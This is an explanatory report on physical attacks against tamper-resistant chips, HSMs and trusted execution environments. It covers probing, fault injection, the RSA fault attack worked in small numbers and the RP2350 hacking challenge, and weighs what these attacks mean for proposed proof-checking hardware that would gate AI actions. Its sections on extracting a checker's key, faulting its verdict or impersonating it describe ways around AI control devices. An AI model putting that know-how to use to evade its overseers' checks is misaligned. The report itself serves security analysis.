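# How tamper-resistant chips, secure elements and hardware security modules have been broken, and at what cost

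## What tamper-resistant hardware promises, and why proof-checking devices would rely on it

Tamper-resistant hardware is designed to protect its secrets and keep working correctly even when an attacker physically holds it. Most computer security is designed to stop attackers who connect over a network. An attacker of tamper-resistant hardware may own the device, examine it in a laboratory and have a dozen more to practise on. A bank card, for example, has to hold a key that neither the cardholder nor a thief can copy.

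Tamper-resistant hardware is common. GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) that manufacturers have shipped more than 80 billion secure elements, one kind of tamper-resistant chip, that follow its specifications. The report also counts 13 billion active bank cards and 1.1 billion electronic passports and identity documents.

In 2023 two researchers proposed a much more demanding use for tamper-resistant hardware. It would stand between a powerful AI system and the physical world, and allow an action only if the action came with a mathematical proof of its safety. Whether that could work depends partly on the mathematics and partly on whether the device that checks the proof can resist attackers who have physical possession of it. Public records of attacks on tamper-resistant hardware go back some thirty years.

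### Four kinds of device

A secure element is a small certified chip that stores keys and computes with them, so the keys never have to leave it. The chip on a bank card is one. The shop's terminal sends it the payment details, and the chip replies with a code that only the card's key could have produced. GlobalPlatform also counts chips built permanently into a phone or into a larger chip as secure elements.

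Many laptops contain a trusted platform module, or TPM, a chip or firmware component that stores keys and records what software the computer started. It typically releases the key to the encrypted disk only if the start-up record matches what is expected. The TPM therefore has to keep the key secret and protect the record from tampering.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device, usually in a data centre, that holds high-value keys behind tamper sensors and signs or decrypts on request. Banks use HSMs to protect the PINs that customers type at cash machines. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes an early model, the Visa security module, as basically a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid cut the power to the memory, which erased the keys. The module kept out the bank's own programmers, so when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank could argue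 that nobody on its staff could have known the PIN.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a main processor that should stay private and unaltered even if the operating system is hostile. Phones use TEEs to check fingerprints and make payments. In cloud computing, a TEE may be an enclave, which holds part of one program, or a confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole operating system. A TEE shares its chip with the software it is supposed to be protected from, whereas many secure elements and TPMs are separate chips.

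Tamper-resistant hardware is also used in everyday things such as printer cartridges, transport tickets and the vending machines that sell codes for prepaid electricity meters, according to the chapter on tamper resistance in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*.

These devices often have to convince a remote party that they are running particular software on particular hardware. They do this through attestation, in which the device signs a statement about its hardware and software. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a private signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the device starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. The remote party sends a fresh random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer, and the device signs that number together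 with the hash. The remote party then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against a list of software it trusts. The remote party never sees the device, so it cannot detect someone who has extracted the signing key and is giving the same answers from an ordinary laptop.

### Watching, disturbing and opening

In the least invasive physical attacks, the attacker only measures the chip as it runs. The current a chip draws varies slightly with the data it handles, and its electromagnetic emissions and timing can too. Such an unintended signal is called a side channel, and a recording of it during one operation is a trace. Occasionally the attacker can read the key almost directly from a single trace, but more often they need to analyse many traces statistically. For example, nobody can find a 128-bit key for the common cipher AES by trying every possibility,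 but an attacker with power traces can guess it one byte at a time. For each of the byte's 256 possible values, they predict what data the chip would handle at some early step, then look for the value whose predictions correlate best with the measured power. Guessing all sixteen bytes this way takes at most 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. The equipment can be modest. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide for testing laboratories from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, mentions an oscilloscope and a resistor. It also warns that a chip with good protection against power measurement may still leak through emissions from one small area of its surface. Some attackers first practise on a copy of the chip whose key they know, to learn what the leakage looks like.

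Fault injection uses a voltage or clock disturbance, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser to force the chip to make an error. The error may skip an instruction, alter a value as it is read from memory or invert the result of a test. Anderson and Kuhn describe a routine that sends a limited number of bytes out of the chip, using a countdown to determine when to stop. If a fault corrupts the countdown, the chip goes on to send the rest of its memory, which may include the keys. An error during encryption can also reveal the key, through the difference between the correct and faulty outputs. ENISA notes that a fault that succeeds only once in 10 or 100 attempts may be enough, depending on how people use the device.

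Invasive attacks open the package and touch or alter the circuit. Acid or milling exposes the silicon, and fine probes then pick up signals from the internal wires. A focused ion beam machine can cut and add wires as small as the chip's own. An attacker can use it to disconnect an alarm, then may return to the cheaper methods. These machines cost several million dollars in 1996, according to Anderson and Kuhn, but attackers on small budgets could rent time on one.

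### Attackers and certificates

The usual classification of attackers comes from IBM, where Abraham and colleagues sorted them into three classes in 1991. Class I attackers are clever outsiders, who are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to look for existing weaknesses. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders, with specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations, which can assemble teams of specialists, use the most advanced tools, design new attacks and recruit Class II attackers to help. An intelligence service is plainly in Class III. A highly capable AI is harder to classify, because it might have the skills of a specialist team but lack a laboratory.

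The boundaries between attacker classes are not firm, and Anderson and Kuhn report that Class I attackers had got access to professional semiconductor equipment through student projects. They put more weight on whether the attacker can be alone with the device. A service engineer could disable the Visa module's tamper circuits on one visit and take the keys on the next, and banks accepted this because they kept the module under observation and controlled the visits. A senior official at a military agency told them that nobody can keep a chip's contents secret from a capable, unsupervised opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". The remark is anonymous and thirty years old, but the main certification scheme for these chips rests on much the same view, because it measures how hard it is to break into a chip.

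That scheme is Common Criteria, an international standard under which licensed laboratories test security products. Its vulnerability grades run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and makers of smart-card chips usually aim for the top one. The laboratory looks for the least demanding attack that works and gives it points for difficulty. For smart cards and similar devices the points are:

| Factor | Steps | Identification | Exploitation |
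|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour, a day, a week, a month; over a month; over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public, restricted, sensitive, critical, critical+ | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, * |
| Samples | under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
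| Equipment | none, standard, specialised, bespoke, multiple bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test units (reprogrammable, or with known secrets) | public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | not applicable |

(An asterisk makes the rating High whatever the other scores.)

The identification score reflects what it takes to work out an attack the first time and show that it succeeds. The exploitation score reflects what it takes to repeat the known attack on one more device, and ENISA assumes that a different person does this using the first attacker's instructions. The laboratory adds the two scores. A total of 15 or less earns the device no rating, 16 to 20 means that it resists attackers of Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High, as AVA_VAN.5 requires.

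Suppose an expert needs three weeks, public documents, a few samples and specialised equipment to find an attack, which scores 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. If a proficient person can then repeat it within a day on the same kind of equipment, exploitation adds 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, and the chip fails with a total of 20. To reach exactly 31, finding the attack might take an expert more than a month, with documents available only under a confidentiality agreement and bespoke equipment (17 points). Each repeat might then take another expert most of a week with the same equipment (14 points). Equipment with a purchase price of up to €10,000 normally counts as standard and anything above €200,000 as bespoke, though the guide lets evaluators reconsider the bespoke class where an attacker could rent the equipment.

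The distinction between finding an attack and repeating it matters greatly when devices share secrets. If the first attack yields a master key common to every unit, exploitation scores zero, because the instructions for repeating the attack can include the key. In ENISA's comparison of two cards, an attack that takes a week is useless against a card that holds only its own keys, because the operator cancels them within days of a reported loss. An attack on a card that holds keys for the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

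An AVA_VAN.5 certificate means that competent evaluators found no attack scoring below 31 in roughly three person-months, which is how long testing a new chip from scratch should take. Attacks that evaluators missed have since broken certified chips. The scale has no level above High, so it doesn't distinguish a chip that a government could break in three months from one that would take it three years.

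The physical part of the American standard, FIPS 140, is mostly a list of features that a device must have, whereas Common Criteria estimates the effort needed to defeat them. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), the current version, sets four levels of security for devices that protect federal data. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarises the physical requirements. Level 1 requires only production-grade components. At Level 2 the device must have an opaque covering and show evidence of tampering. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and covers and doors that detect opening and respond to it. Level 4 extends the detection to an envelope around the device, and adds protection against abnormal operating conditions and fault injection. The usual response to tampering is to erase the keys, which is called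 zeroisation.

### The proposal for proof-checking devices

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who runs the company Beneficial AI Research, start from the observation that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. They argue that people don't need to trust a powerful AI, or even understand it. People can demand a proof that any action it proposes complies with a safety rule, have a machine check the proof, and refuse the action if the check fails.

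A DNA synthesis machine, one of the devices they want to protect, shows how the pieces fit. People first write the rule as a formal specification, with help from AI. For the synthesiser it might say that no sequence the machine produces may belong to some defined dangerous set. (Defining that set is hard, and no hardware will help with it.)

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is a program that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy the specification. Its original uses were modest, such as showing that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs too complex for people to discover. The AI may write the program and the proof, but never the checker. They rely on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding one can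 be very hard, but checking one only means going through it step by step. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, points to another of 708 lines. Either is short enough for a person to read and understand.

A provable contract connects the proof checker to the physical world by having secure hardware check compliance before an action takes place. According to Omohundro, the contract carries out the action if and only if the proof verifies. Provably compliant hardware is machinery governed by such a contract. A compliant synthesiser would make nothing without a valid proof, and a compliant graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, would run no code without one. Meta-contracts would set how people may change the rules, for instance by a specified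 voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply these contracts first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the processors that run advanced AI, along with their factories and supply chains.

An attacker may tamper with the box itself, so the design includes sensors that would detect changes in temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. A precise rule would determine when the device warns other devices and when it erases the keys. If the box guards something dangerous in itself, such as a pathogen, the device might destroy that as well. However, anyone who can set off the sensors can disable the device. The proposal cites existing products as offering secure storage and computation, including Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE.

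The claim for the finished system is that "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". But a proof about a chip applies to a mathematical description of it, and physical attacks use things that the usual description leaves out. A logic diagram doesn't include the current the chip draws or a laser pulse that hits it. For the theorem to cover such things, somebody has to add them to the model and then show that the sensors catch every physically possible intrusion, which the proposal lists as a research problem.

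Later statements of the goal are narrower. In an online comment, Omohundro describes designing systems so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot, for example, make them leak their keys. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists tamper-evident sensors and secure memory among the components still to be created, and its initial goal is to demonstrate that hardware with provable security properties is possible. It also suggests a smaller exercise, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. The commenter had earlier declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the broader framework to which the proposal belongs. The lock seems a fair test because it is far simpler than a chip, so a failure would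 be hard to excuse.

### What the checker has to protect

The checker in a DNA synthesiser needs to keep little secret. The rule and the proof can both be public. If the checker sits in the same sealed case as the machinery and switches it on and off directly, it needs no secrets, only integrity, meaning that it does what its design says. It needs a secret key when an approval has to be sent elsewhere, whether along a cable to a separate machine or across the world to a regulator who wants to know that the checker is in place. The approval then has to be signed with a key that nobody else has.

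If secrecy fails, a thief can copy the key and use it at any distance. The theft may leave no trace, so the damage continues until somebody notices and cancels the key. An attacker who instead uses a fault to break the integrity of the check usually has to be at the machine and cause the fault again for every forbidden action, unless the fault lets them install software that stays.

Anderson's *Security Engineering* points out that where only integrity and availability matter, replication can sometimes replace tamper resistance, with several servers performing the same transaction and voting on the result. This suits proof-checking well because any number of independent checkers can read the same proof, but voting helps little if all the checkers are the same chip with the same flaw. Threshold schemes can also protect a signing key by dividing it so that no single machine holds the whole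 key. Zeroisation protects secrets directly, but it protects integrity only if the machinery cannot move without a fresh signature, so that a checker whose key has been erased cannot approve anything.

The most direct way to defeat such a device is to read out its signing key. An attacker who has the key can sign an approval for any sequence without using the checker or supplying a proof, and the synthesiser will accept that approval as genuine.

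An attacker can also make the checker accept a false proof without extracting the key. The checker's three hundred lines are few enough to examine completely, so an ordinary programming mistake is unlikely to survive. But however long the proof, the result is a single yes or no, and a fault that flips it has the same effect as a valid proof. Designers can repeat the test or store the answer in several places, which raises the number of faults an attacker needs. An attacker with the synthesiser on a bench might also bypass the checker and drive the pumps directly, so the contract has to govern the whole machine as well as the chip that reads the proofs.

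In an impersonation attack, the attacker deceives a remote regulator by having a computer that checks no proofs attest that it is a genuine proof-checking device. This requires an attestation key, but the key doesn't have to come from the machine the attacker wants to misuse. If the regulator accepts a signature from any genuine device, the attacker needs to break only one and can choose the least guarded.

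## Smart cards and early security processors opened and probed in the laboratory

Pay television was an early large-scale test of tamper-resistant chips. A broadcaster encrypts its channels and gives each subscriber a smart card with the keys to decrypt them. A pirate who reads out the contents of one card can sell clones that let people watch the same channels without paying the broadcaster. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn's *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999), from around 1994 pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of card processor used in European pay-TV, and later those used in America and Asia.

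Some early pirates defeated pay-TV smart cards with a piece of tape. The first cards had a separate contact for the high voltage needed to change their memory. Broadcasters sent out cards with every channel enabled, then switched off the unpaid ones with a signal over the air. Anderson and Kuhn recount that subscribers taped over the contact so that the card could not store the change, cancelled their subscriptions and went on watching. Later cards generated the voltage on the chip, so to block it an attacker had to find the right component under a microscope and destroy it.

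Professional laboratories also attacked smart cards. According to a BBC documentary, a competitor's laboratory read out a card that the French company Canal Plus had called unhackable. The Berlin researcher Dmitry Nedospasov played part of the documentary in a 2013 talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

### An invasive attack in order

The chip in a smart card sits under hardened resin. Strong acid removes the resin without harming the silicon or the stored data, leaving a working chip whose surface an attacker can see and touch. Anderson and Kuhn did this with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy, and several undergraduates reported doing the same.

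Next the attackers map the chip. They photograph its surface through a microscope, in overlapping pictures that may form a mosaic several metres across, then strip off the top layers and photograph what lies beneath. Designers build most chips from a stock of standard gates, so the same shapes recur, and someone with practice can read the pictures almost like a circuit diagram. If the processor is a familiar type, the attacker only has to find the bus, the set of parallel wires that carries data between memory and processor. Later pay-TV cards contained custom encryption circuits, so pirates had to reconstruct several thousand transistors, which was still manageable. A Cambridge team mapped the whole of Intel's 80386, a mainstream PC processor, in two weeks, though they usually needed about six samples to get a chip right.

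The photographs can also show the contents of read-only memory directly. This memory rarely holds keys, but it holds much of the card's program, which helps in planning a cheaper attack.

A focused ion beam lets attackers reach wires that are too deep or too fine for a needle. The operator drills down to the wire, fills the hole with metal and leaves a pad on the surface that a needle can touch. The beam can also reconnect blown fuses. Factories test each chip through a circuit with access to the memory, then blow a fuse to disable the circuit. Attackers have reconnected this fuse and used the test circuit to dump the entire memory.

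The last stage is microprobing, in which the attacker reads the bus with fine needles while the chip runs. A bus usually has more than twenty lines, too many to probe at once, so the attacker repeats the same transaction with two to four needles in different places and combines the recordings. Pay-TV cards could not prevent such replays. To recognise an old message, a card would have to keep a count in memory that wears out after 10,000 to a million writes. Some cards handled over a thousand messages an hour, which would have worn out the counter in ten hours to six weeks.

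An attacker listening to the bus sees only the data that the program fetches, and pay-TV cards held keys that would not be used for weeks. Anderson and Kuhn describe how pirates used an ion beam to cut nearly all of the processor off the bus, leaving the program counter, which steps through memory addresses in order. The chip then fetches every byte in turn, and the attacker can read the whole memory with a single needle. Some cards could be read without this step because their programmers had them compute a checksum over memory at every start, as a safety measure, which sent all the contents across the bus.

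The table compares prices from the two 1990s papers with later ones. *Failure Analysis (FA) Equipment*, an undated price list, covers most of the laboratory equipment. The ion beam figures come from *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025). Dexter and Nohl priced the home-made probing station part by part in *Low Cost Chip Microprobing* (2012).

| Stage | 1996–1999 | Later |
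|---|---|---|
| Removing the package | $30 in materials | $5,000–15,000 for a fume hood and glassware; $20,000–30,000 for an automatic machine |
| Imaging | Any good optical microscope | $10,000–50,000 for a high-power optical microscope; $300,000–400,000 for a scanning electron microscope |
| Focused ion beam, bought | Several million dollars (1996); under $500,000 (1999) | Several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run |
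| Focused ion beam, rented | A few hundred dollars an hour | About $200 an hour; two to three times that with an operator |
| Microprobing | Tens of thousands of dollars to over $100,000 new; under $10,000 for a complete second-hand set-up | $40,000–100,000 new; about €2,400 home-made |

The rental price matters most here, because someone stealing a key may need the machine for only a day or two. At the 2025 rates, eight hours with an operator costs $3,200 to $4,800. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) puts the cost of ion beam work at over $100,000 and calls it impractical for most attacks that need repeated faults. That objection is reasonable for those attacks, but it does not apply when the attacker has to read a key only once.

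An expensive attack on one card can make attacks on later cards cheap. Kömmerling and Kuhn repeatedly saw pirates open one card to learn how it worked, then use that knowledge to design an attack through the card's ordinary contacts that could be repeated on another card within seconds. In Common Criteria terms, nearly all the cost of the ion beam fell under identification rather than exploitation.

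### The Dallas DS5002FP

The most striking attack of the period, on Dallas Semiconductor's DS5002FP microcontroller, was done without opening the chip's package. The DS5002FP was used in payment terminals and pay-TV systems. A European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure processors on general sale.

The chip kept its program and data in ordinary memory outside the package, but encrypted both the bytes and their addresses. It decrypted each byte as it arrived. Each chip had its own key, held in a battery-backed register that an alarm could erase. One version also had a protective metal layer against probes. Anyone who tapped the wires to the memory would see encrypted bytes, mixed with random dummy reads.

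Kuhn's attack worked because the chip would execute whatever bytes it received. He replaced some of them with guesses and watched the result. One of the chip's instructions is three bytes long and sends its third byte out through the chip's pins. Kuhn did not know the encrypted form of the first two bytes, but there are only 65,536 possible pairs, and his circuit tried more than 300 a second, so the search took less than four minutes. Once he had the right pair, any byte he put in third place came out decrypted. He then tried all 256 values to get the complete decryption table for that address.

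He then moved the instruction along by one address and searched again. Because he already had one table, this typically took fewer than 2,500 attempts, and the searches got faster as he built more tables. With enough tables, he could encrypt a short program of his own that made the chip send out all its memory.

A stronger cipher would not have helped, because the chip encrypted one byte at a time and a byte has only 256 possible values. The chip also could not tell whether the bytes it read back from memory were the ones it had stored. Kuhn broke it in less than three months in a student laboratory, using a PC, less than $100 of electronic parts and a test clip costing about $200. Anderson and Kuhn therefore count the attack as the work of a Class I attacker, a clever outsider. The attack yielded all the secrets of some pay-TV systems and opened a code lock that Germany's information security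 agency had offered as a challenge.

### Faults, parity bits and keys that outlast the power

*Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) examines what people could do with equipment costing at most a few thousand dollars. One method finds a key without reading it. It works on DES, the cipher banks usually used at the time, because each byte of a stored DES key includes a parity bit that makes the number of ones odd. An attacker who knows where the key is can use two needles to force one bit to 1 and then run the card. If the card works normally, the bit was already 1, and if it reports a key error, the bit was 0. The attacker restores the bit if necessary and moves on to the next.

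Another attack needs only one fault during an RSA signature. The public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. To save time, many cards compute the signature *S* of a message *M* separately modulo *p* and modulo *q*, then combine the halves. A correct signature satisfies *Sᵉ* = *M* modulo *n*, where *e* is public. If a fault spoils only the *q* half, the equation still holds modulo *p* but fails modulo *q*. So *Sᵉ* − *M* is a multiple of *p* but not of *q*, and

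gcd(*n*, *Sᵉ* − *M*) = *p*.

That factorises *n* and reveals the private key. Almost any error in that half of the calculation works, so the attacker doesn't need precise timing. Anderson and Kuhn point out that a dishonest shop's payment terminal could cause the fault, work out the key and send the bank a correct signature during one purchase.

Anderson and Kuhn also examined a bank's security module from the late 1980s, which, like the Visa module, used a lid switch to cut power to the memory holding its keys. Static memory that has held the same values for a long time can return to them when power comes back. In this module the master keys were almost intact, with 5 to 10% of the bits wrong, and the parity bits showed which bytes needed correcting. They estimate that correcting the errors would take about 2³⁰ operations if no byte contains two errors, compared with 2⁵⁰ without the parity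 bits.

### Meshes, sensors and better designs

By 1999 some makers had covered their chips with a sensor mesh, a layer of fine wires that raises an alarm if anyone breaks or shorts them. Kömmerling and Kuhn found surprising mistakes in products already on sale. On one card the bus extended several micrometres past the edge of the mesh, where a needle could reach it. Another mesh contained wires that an attacker could cut without setting off the alarm. The worst mistake was relying on the card's software to erase the memory after a breach set a flag, because a common way of reading out a chip begins by disabling that software.

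A mesh without these mistakes makes manual probing difficult, but an ion beam can drill between its wires, or open a window in it and reconnect the cut wires around the edge. IOActive (2007) reports that the security firm Flylogic broke a mesh design in use since 1995 without an ion beam. Light sensors, which should detect that someone has removed the package, had proved of little use because attackers could easily bypass them.

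Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended building each defence into something the chip needs in order to run. Because an ordinary alarm is easy to disconnect, they designed one that the chip must trigger during every start-up, so the chip will not work without it. They also proposed a program counter that cannot advance more than 127 bytes without a jump instruction, so that pirates could not use it to step through the memory. They suggested placing the test circuit on the neighbouring chip's part of the silicon wafer, so that sawing the chips apart cuts its connections.

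One proposed defence against outside interference was a randomised internal clock. After 1,000 ticks of the external clock, a chip with this defence would almost certainly have executed between 200 and 300 cycles, but an attacker could not predict which instruction it had reached.

Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against carefully planned attacks with an ion beam. A card has no battery, so an attacker can remove its alarms while it is off. Larger modules with their own power supply can erase their keys at any time, which they considered highly effective.

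The nuclear weapons establishment went much further. Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access. Both were for verifying arms treaties, and only one was ever deployed. It was designed to detect tampering, and held seismic sensors in a steel tube inside a concrete-filled drill hole, which inspectors visited at random. For keys that must never get out, such as the firing codes of nuclear weapons, they concluded that the owner had better use explosives and guard the device too. After 1 mm fragments of chip survived the protective detonation of one control device, programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than 1 mm apart.

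### Encrypted memory and the back of the chip

Card makers also began to encrypt the memory inside the chip, so that a needle on the memory's wires would pick up only ciphertext. But a processor cannot execute encrypted instructions, so the data has to be decrypted somewhere between the memory and the processor. An attacker with a map of the chip can follow the wires to that point and read the decrypted data without understanding the cipher. *How microprobing can attack encrypted memory* (2017) lists probing inside the processor as one of the ways around encryption, along with the slower job of reconstructing the decryption circuit.

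Meshes became better and denser, though Christopher Tarnovsky still got past the front defences of an Infineon security chip in 2010. The back of the chip remained unprotected. A chip's wiring lies on top of its transistors, and beneath them is a few hundred micrometres of plain silicon that infrared light can pass through. Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues (2013), in *Breaking and entering through the silicon*, attacked from the back.

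Nedospasov explained the method in his Chaos Computer Club talk. A polishing machine first thins the silicon to about 25 micrometres, which has little effect on the chip, though it may run warmer. The researchers found their position with an infrared camera, used an ion beam to dig a trench to a wire in the third metal layer, and deposited a contact for a needle. Their first attempt shorted two wires, which they then separated with the beam. Going in from the back means removing several hundred micrometres of silicon, while going in from the front means getting through only ten micrometres of wiring, but the silicon contains nothing to damage. Many phone processors are already mounted with their backs facing up.

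Chips can also leak information as light through their backs. A transistor emits a photon roughly once in 10,000 switches, so an infrared camera can show which parts of a chip are active, but only after the chip repeats the operation millions of times. Some cards permanently disable themselves after about 65,000 uses, which seriously hinders cameras and much side-channel work. This is one reason a well-equipped attacker may prefer a probing needle, which needs to work only once.

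According to the abstract of the talk for the Chaos Computer Club (2013), chip makers could do little against such attacks at the time. Researchers have since designed defences. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) presents circuits that protect the back of chips mounted face down. *iPROBE* proposes adding a metal shield to the back and connecting it through the silicon to the one on the front, which would increase chip area by 16%. The back shield would lengthen the attack by adding steps, such as removing the shield and rerouting its connections.

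### Have smaller transistors made this harder?

Smart-card chips of 1999 had features of 500 to 1,000 nanometres and two layers of metal. By 2013 a modern card might have had five to eight layers, and an Intel processor about fifteen. Nedospasov expected no difficulty attacking chips from the back at 90 nanometres, but more difficulty at 45. Infrared light cannot resolve such small details, which *Finding the AES Bits in the Haystack* calls a major obstacle for optical methods on modern chips.

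Mapping a whole chip has become harder. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Most of the silicon studies that give a process size cover 180 to 28 nanometres, sizes that manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover FinFETs, the raised transistors that followed at 22 nanometres and below, and none cover the next generation. Modern chips can have billions of transistors, and the equipment for preparing and photographing them costs millions of dollars. Image-recognition software trained on one chip often does badly on another. The survey describes full automation as unrealistic, but the two papers it cites for this date from 2018 and 2020, so they are weak evidence of what current AI could do.

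An attacker who wants a key, however, rarely needs to map the whole chip, and the results on small parts are more worrying. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (January 2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues read a type of memory that its supplier had called virtually impossible to read, after a day of preparation and a few hours with an ion beam. They estimate that the older method of slicing out and imaging individual bits would have cost over half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (November 2026), Plin used light emission and a laser to reopen a locked debugging port on the same 40-nanometre chip.

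The evidence is thinner for chips below 40 nanometres. *iPROBE* modelled ion beam attacks on FinFET chips at 14, 10 and 7 nanometres and found them all vulnerable, but a geometric model is much weaker evidence than a key read from a real chip. DFG's *nanoEBeam*, a German project that ran from 2020 to 2025, set out to probe nanoscale chips from the back with electron beams, which can resolve finer details than light. *Special session* (2021), a review of attacks through the back, argues that people misjudge how complex such attacks are on modern technology.

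Smaller transistors have raised the cost of equipment and of mapping a chip, but attackers who knew the layout of a 40-nanometre chip could still extract its key in less than a week. There is hardly any public evidence on whether the newest chips resist such attacks. Karadağ and colleagues note that because this work is expensive, it is used mainly in national security and supply-chain assurance. The shortage of papers on small transistors is therefore a poor guide to what a state laboratory can do.

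## A microcontroller whose maker paid people to break it: the Raspberry Pi RP2350

Zonenberg and Plin attacked the RP2350, a 40-nanometre chip that the British computer maker Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. It is a microcontroller, a small general-purpose computer on a single chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* gives its price as $1.10, or 80 cents in bulk, and mentions displays and synthesisers among the products that contain it.

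The RP2350 is a microcontroller, not a certified secure element. *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* (Hériveaux, 2020) describes ordinary microcontrollers as cheap and weak against hardware attacks. Raspberry Pi gave the RP2350 several countermeasures, but the certificate it sought at launch, PSA Certified Level 2, mainly concerns attacks through software. The chip is a useful case because Raspberry Pi published its start-up code and paid people to attack it, and the attackers published their methods. Makers of certified chips usually keep such details confidential.

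### How a disturbance becomes a wrong decision

Most of the attacks used fault injection. A processor works in steps set by a clock. Between two ticks, signals pass through a chain of logic gates, and at the next tick storage cells record whatever has arrived. The designer makes the clock slow enough for the slowest signal to arrive in time. If the supply voltage briefly dips, the gates slow down and a cell may record the wrong value. A clock tick that comes too early has the same effect. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the two methods, both known as glitching, produced identical faults.

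An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip induces a brief voltage in the circuit beneath it. The pulse disturbs only part of the chip, and the attacker doesn't have to open the package. A laser is more precise. Its light frees electrons in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a single bit, but the attacker first has to expose the silicon.

The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. Instructions are stored as bits, so a fault may change an instruction into one that does nothing important, in effect making the processor skip a step. For example, a program may compare two fingerprints and jump to an error routine if they differ. If the processor skips the jump, the program continues as though they matched.

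In their survey, Liu and colleagues price glitching equipment at $50 to $600, electromagnetic equipment at $4,000 to over $10,000, and lasers at $500 to over $50,000. They give success rates of 1.4% for glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. These rates come from separate experiments, so they are a poor basis for comparing the methods. Liu and colleagues also mention precisely timed clock glitches that worked every time.

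### One faulty signature, in small numbers

In 1997 Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton published an attack on RSA signatures that is the classic example of what a fault can do to cryptography. Anderson and Kuhn imagined it taking place in a dishonest shop's terminal. An example with small numbers shows how little the attacker needs.

If the secret primes are *p* = 11 and *q* = 17, then *n* = 187. The public exponent is 3 and the private one is 107. To sign the message 2, the card has to compute 2¹⁰⁷ modulo 187. It saves time by working modulo 11 and modulo 17 separately, which gives 7 and 8. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number below 187 leaves remainder 7 when divided by 11 and remainder 8 when divided by 17. The signature is that number, 161. Anyone can check it, because 161³ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 187.

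Now suppose a fault flips one bit in the second half, so that 8 becomes 9. The card combines 7 and 9 and sends out 128. The attacker cubes this and gets 134 modulo 187 instead of 2. The difference from the message is 132, and

gcd(187, 132) = 11.

Dividing 187 by 11 gives 17, so the attacker has both primes. In a typical real key, *n* has 617 digits, and no published method can factorise it in a practical time, but a computer can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers that size in a fraction of a second.

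The card can check each signature with the public exponent before sending it, so the attacker needs a second fault to skip the check. Several of the RP2350's defences work the same way.

### The chip's defences and the prize

When its owner turns on secure boot, the RP2350 should start only software that the owner has signed. It checks the signature using a fingerprint of the owner's public key, kept in one-time-programmable memory, where a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The same memory holds secret keys, locks that control who may read them, and a flag that permanently disables the debugging port, through which an engineer could otherwise read memory and control the processor. The chip stores eight copies of each critical flag and treats the flag as set if at least three copies are set. It stores three copies of each lock and uses the value that most of them hold.

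Glitch detectors halt the chip if they sense a disturbance. A redundancy coprocessor also checks that the start-up program runs its steps in order, and adds random delays so an attacker cannot tell exactly when an instruction will run.

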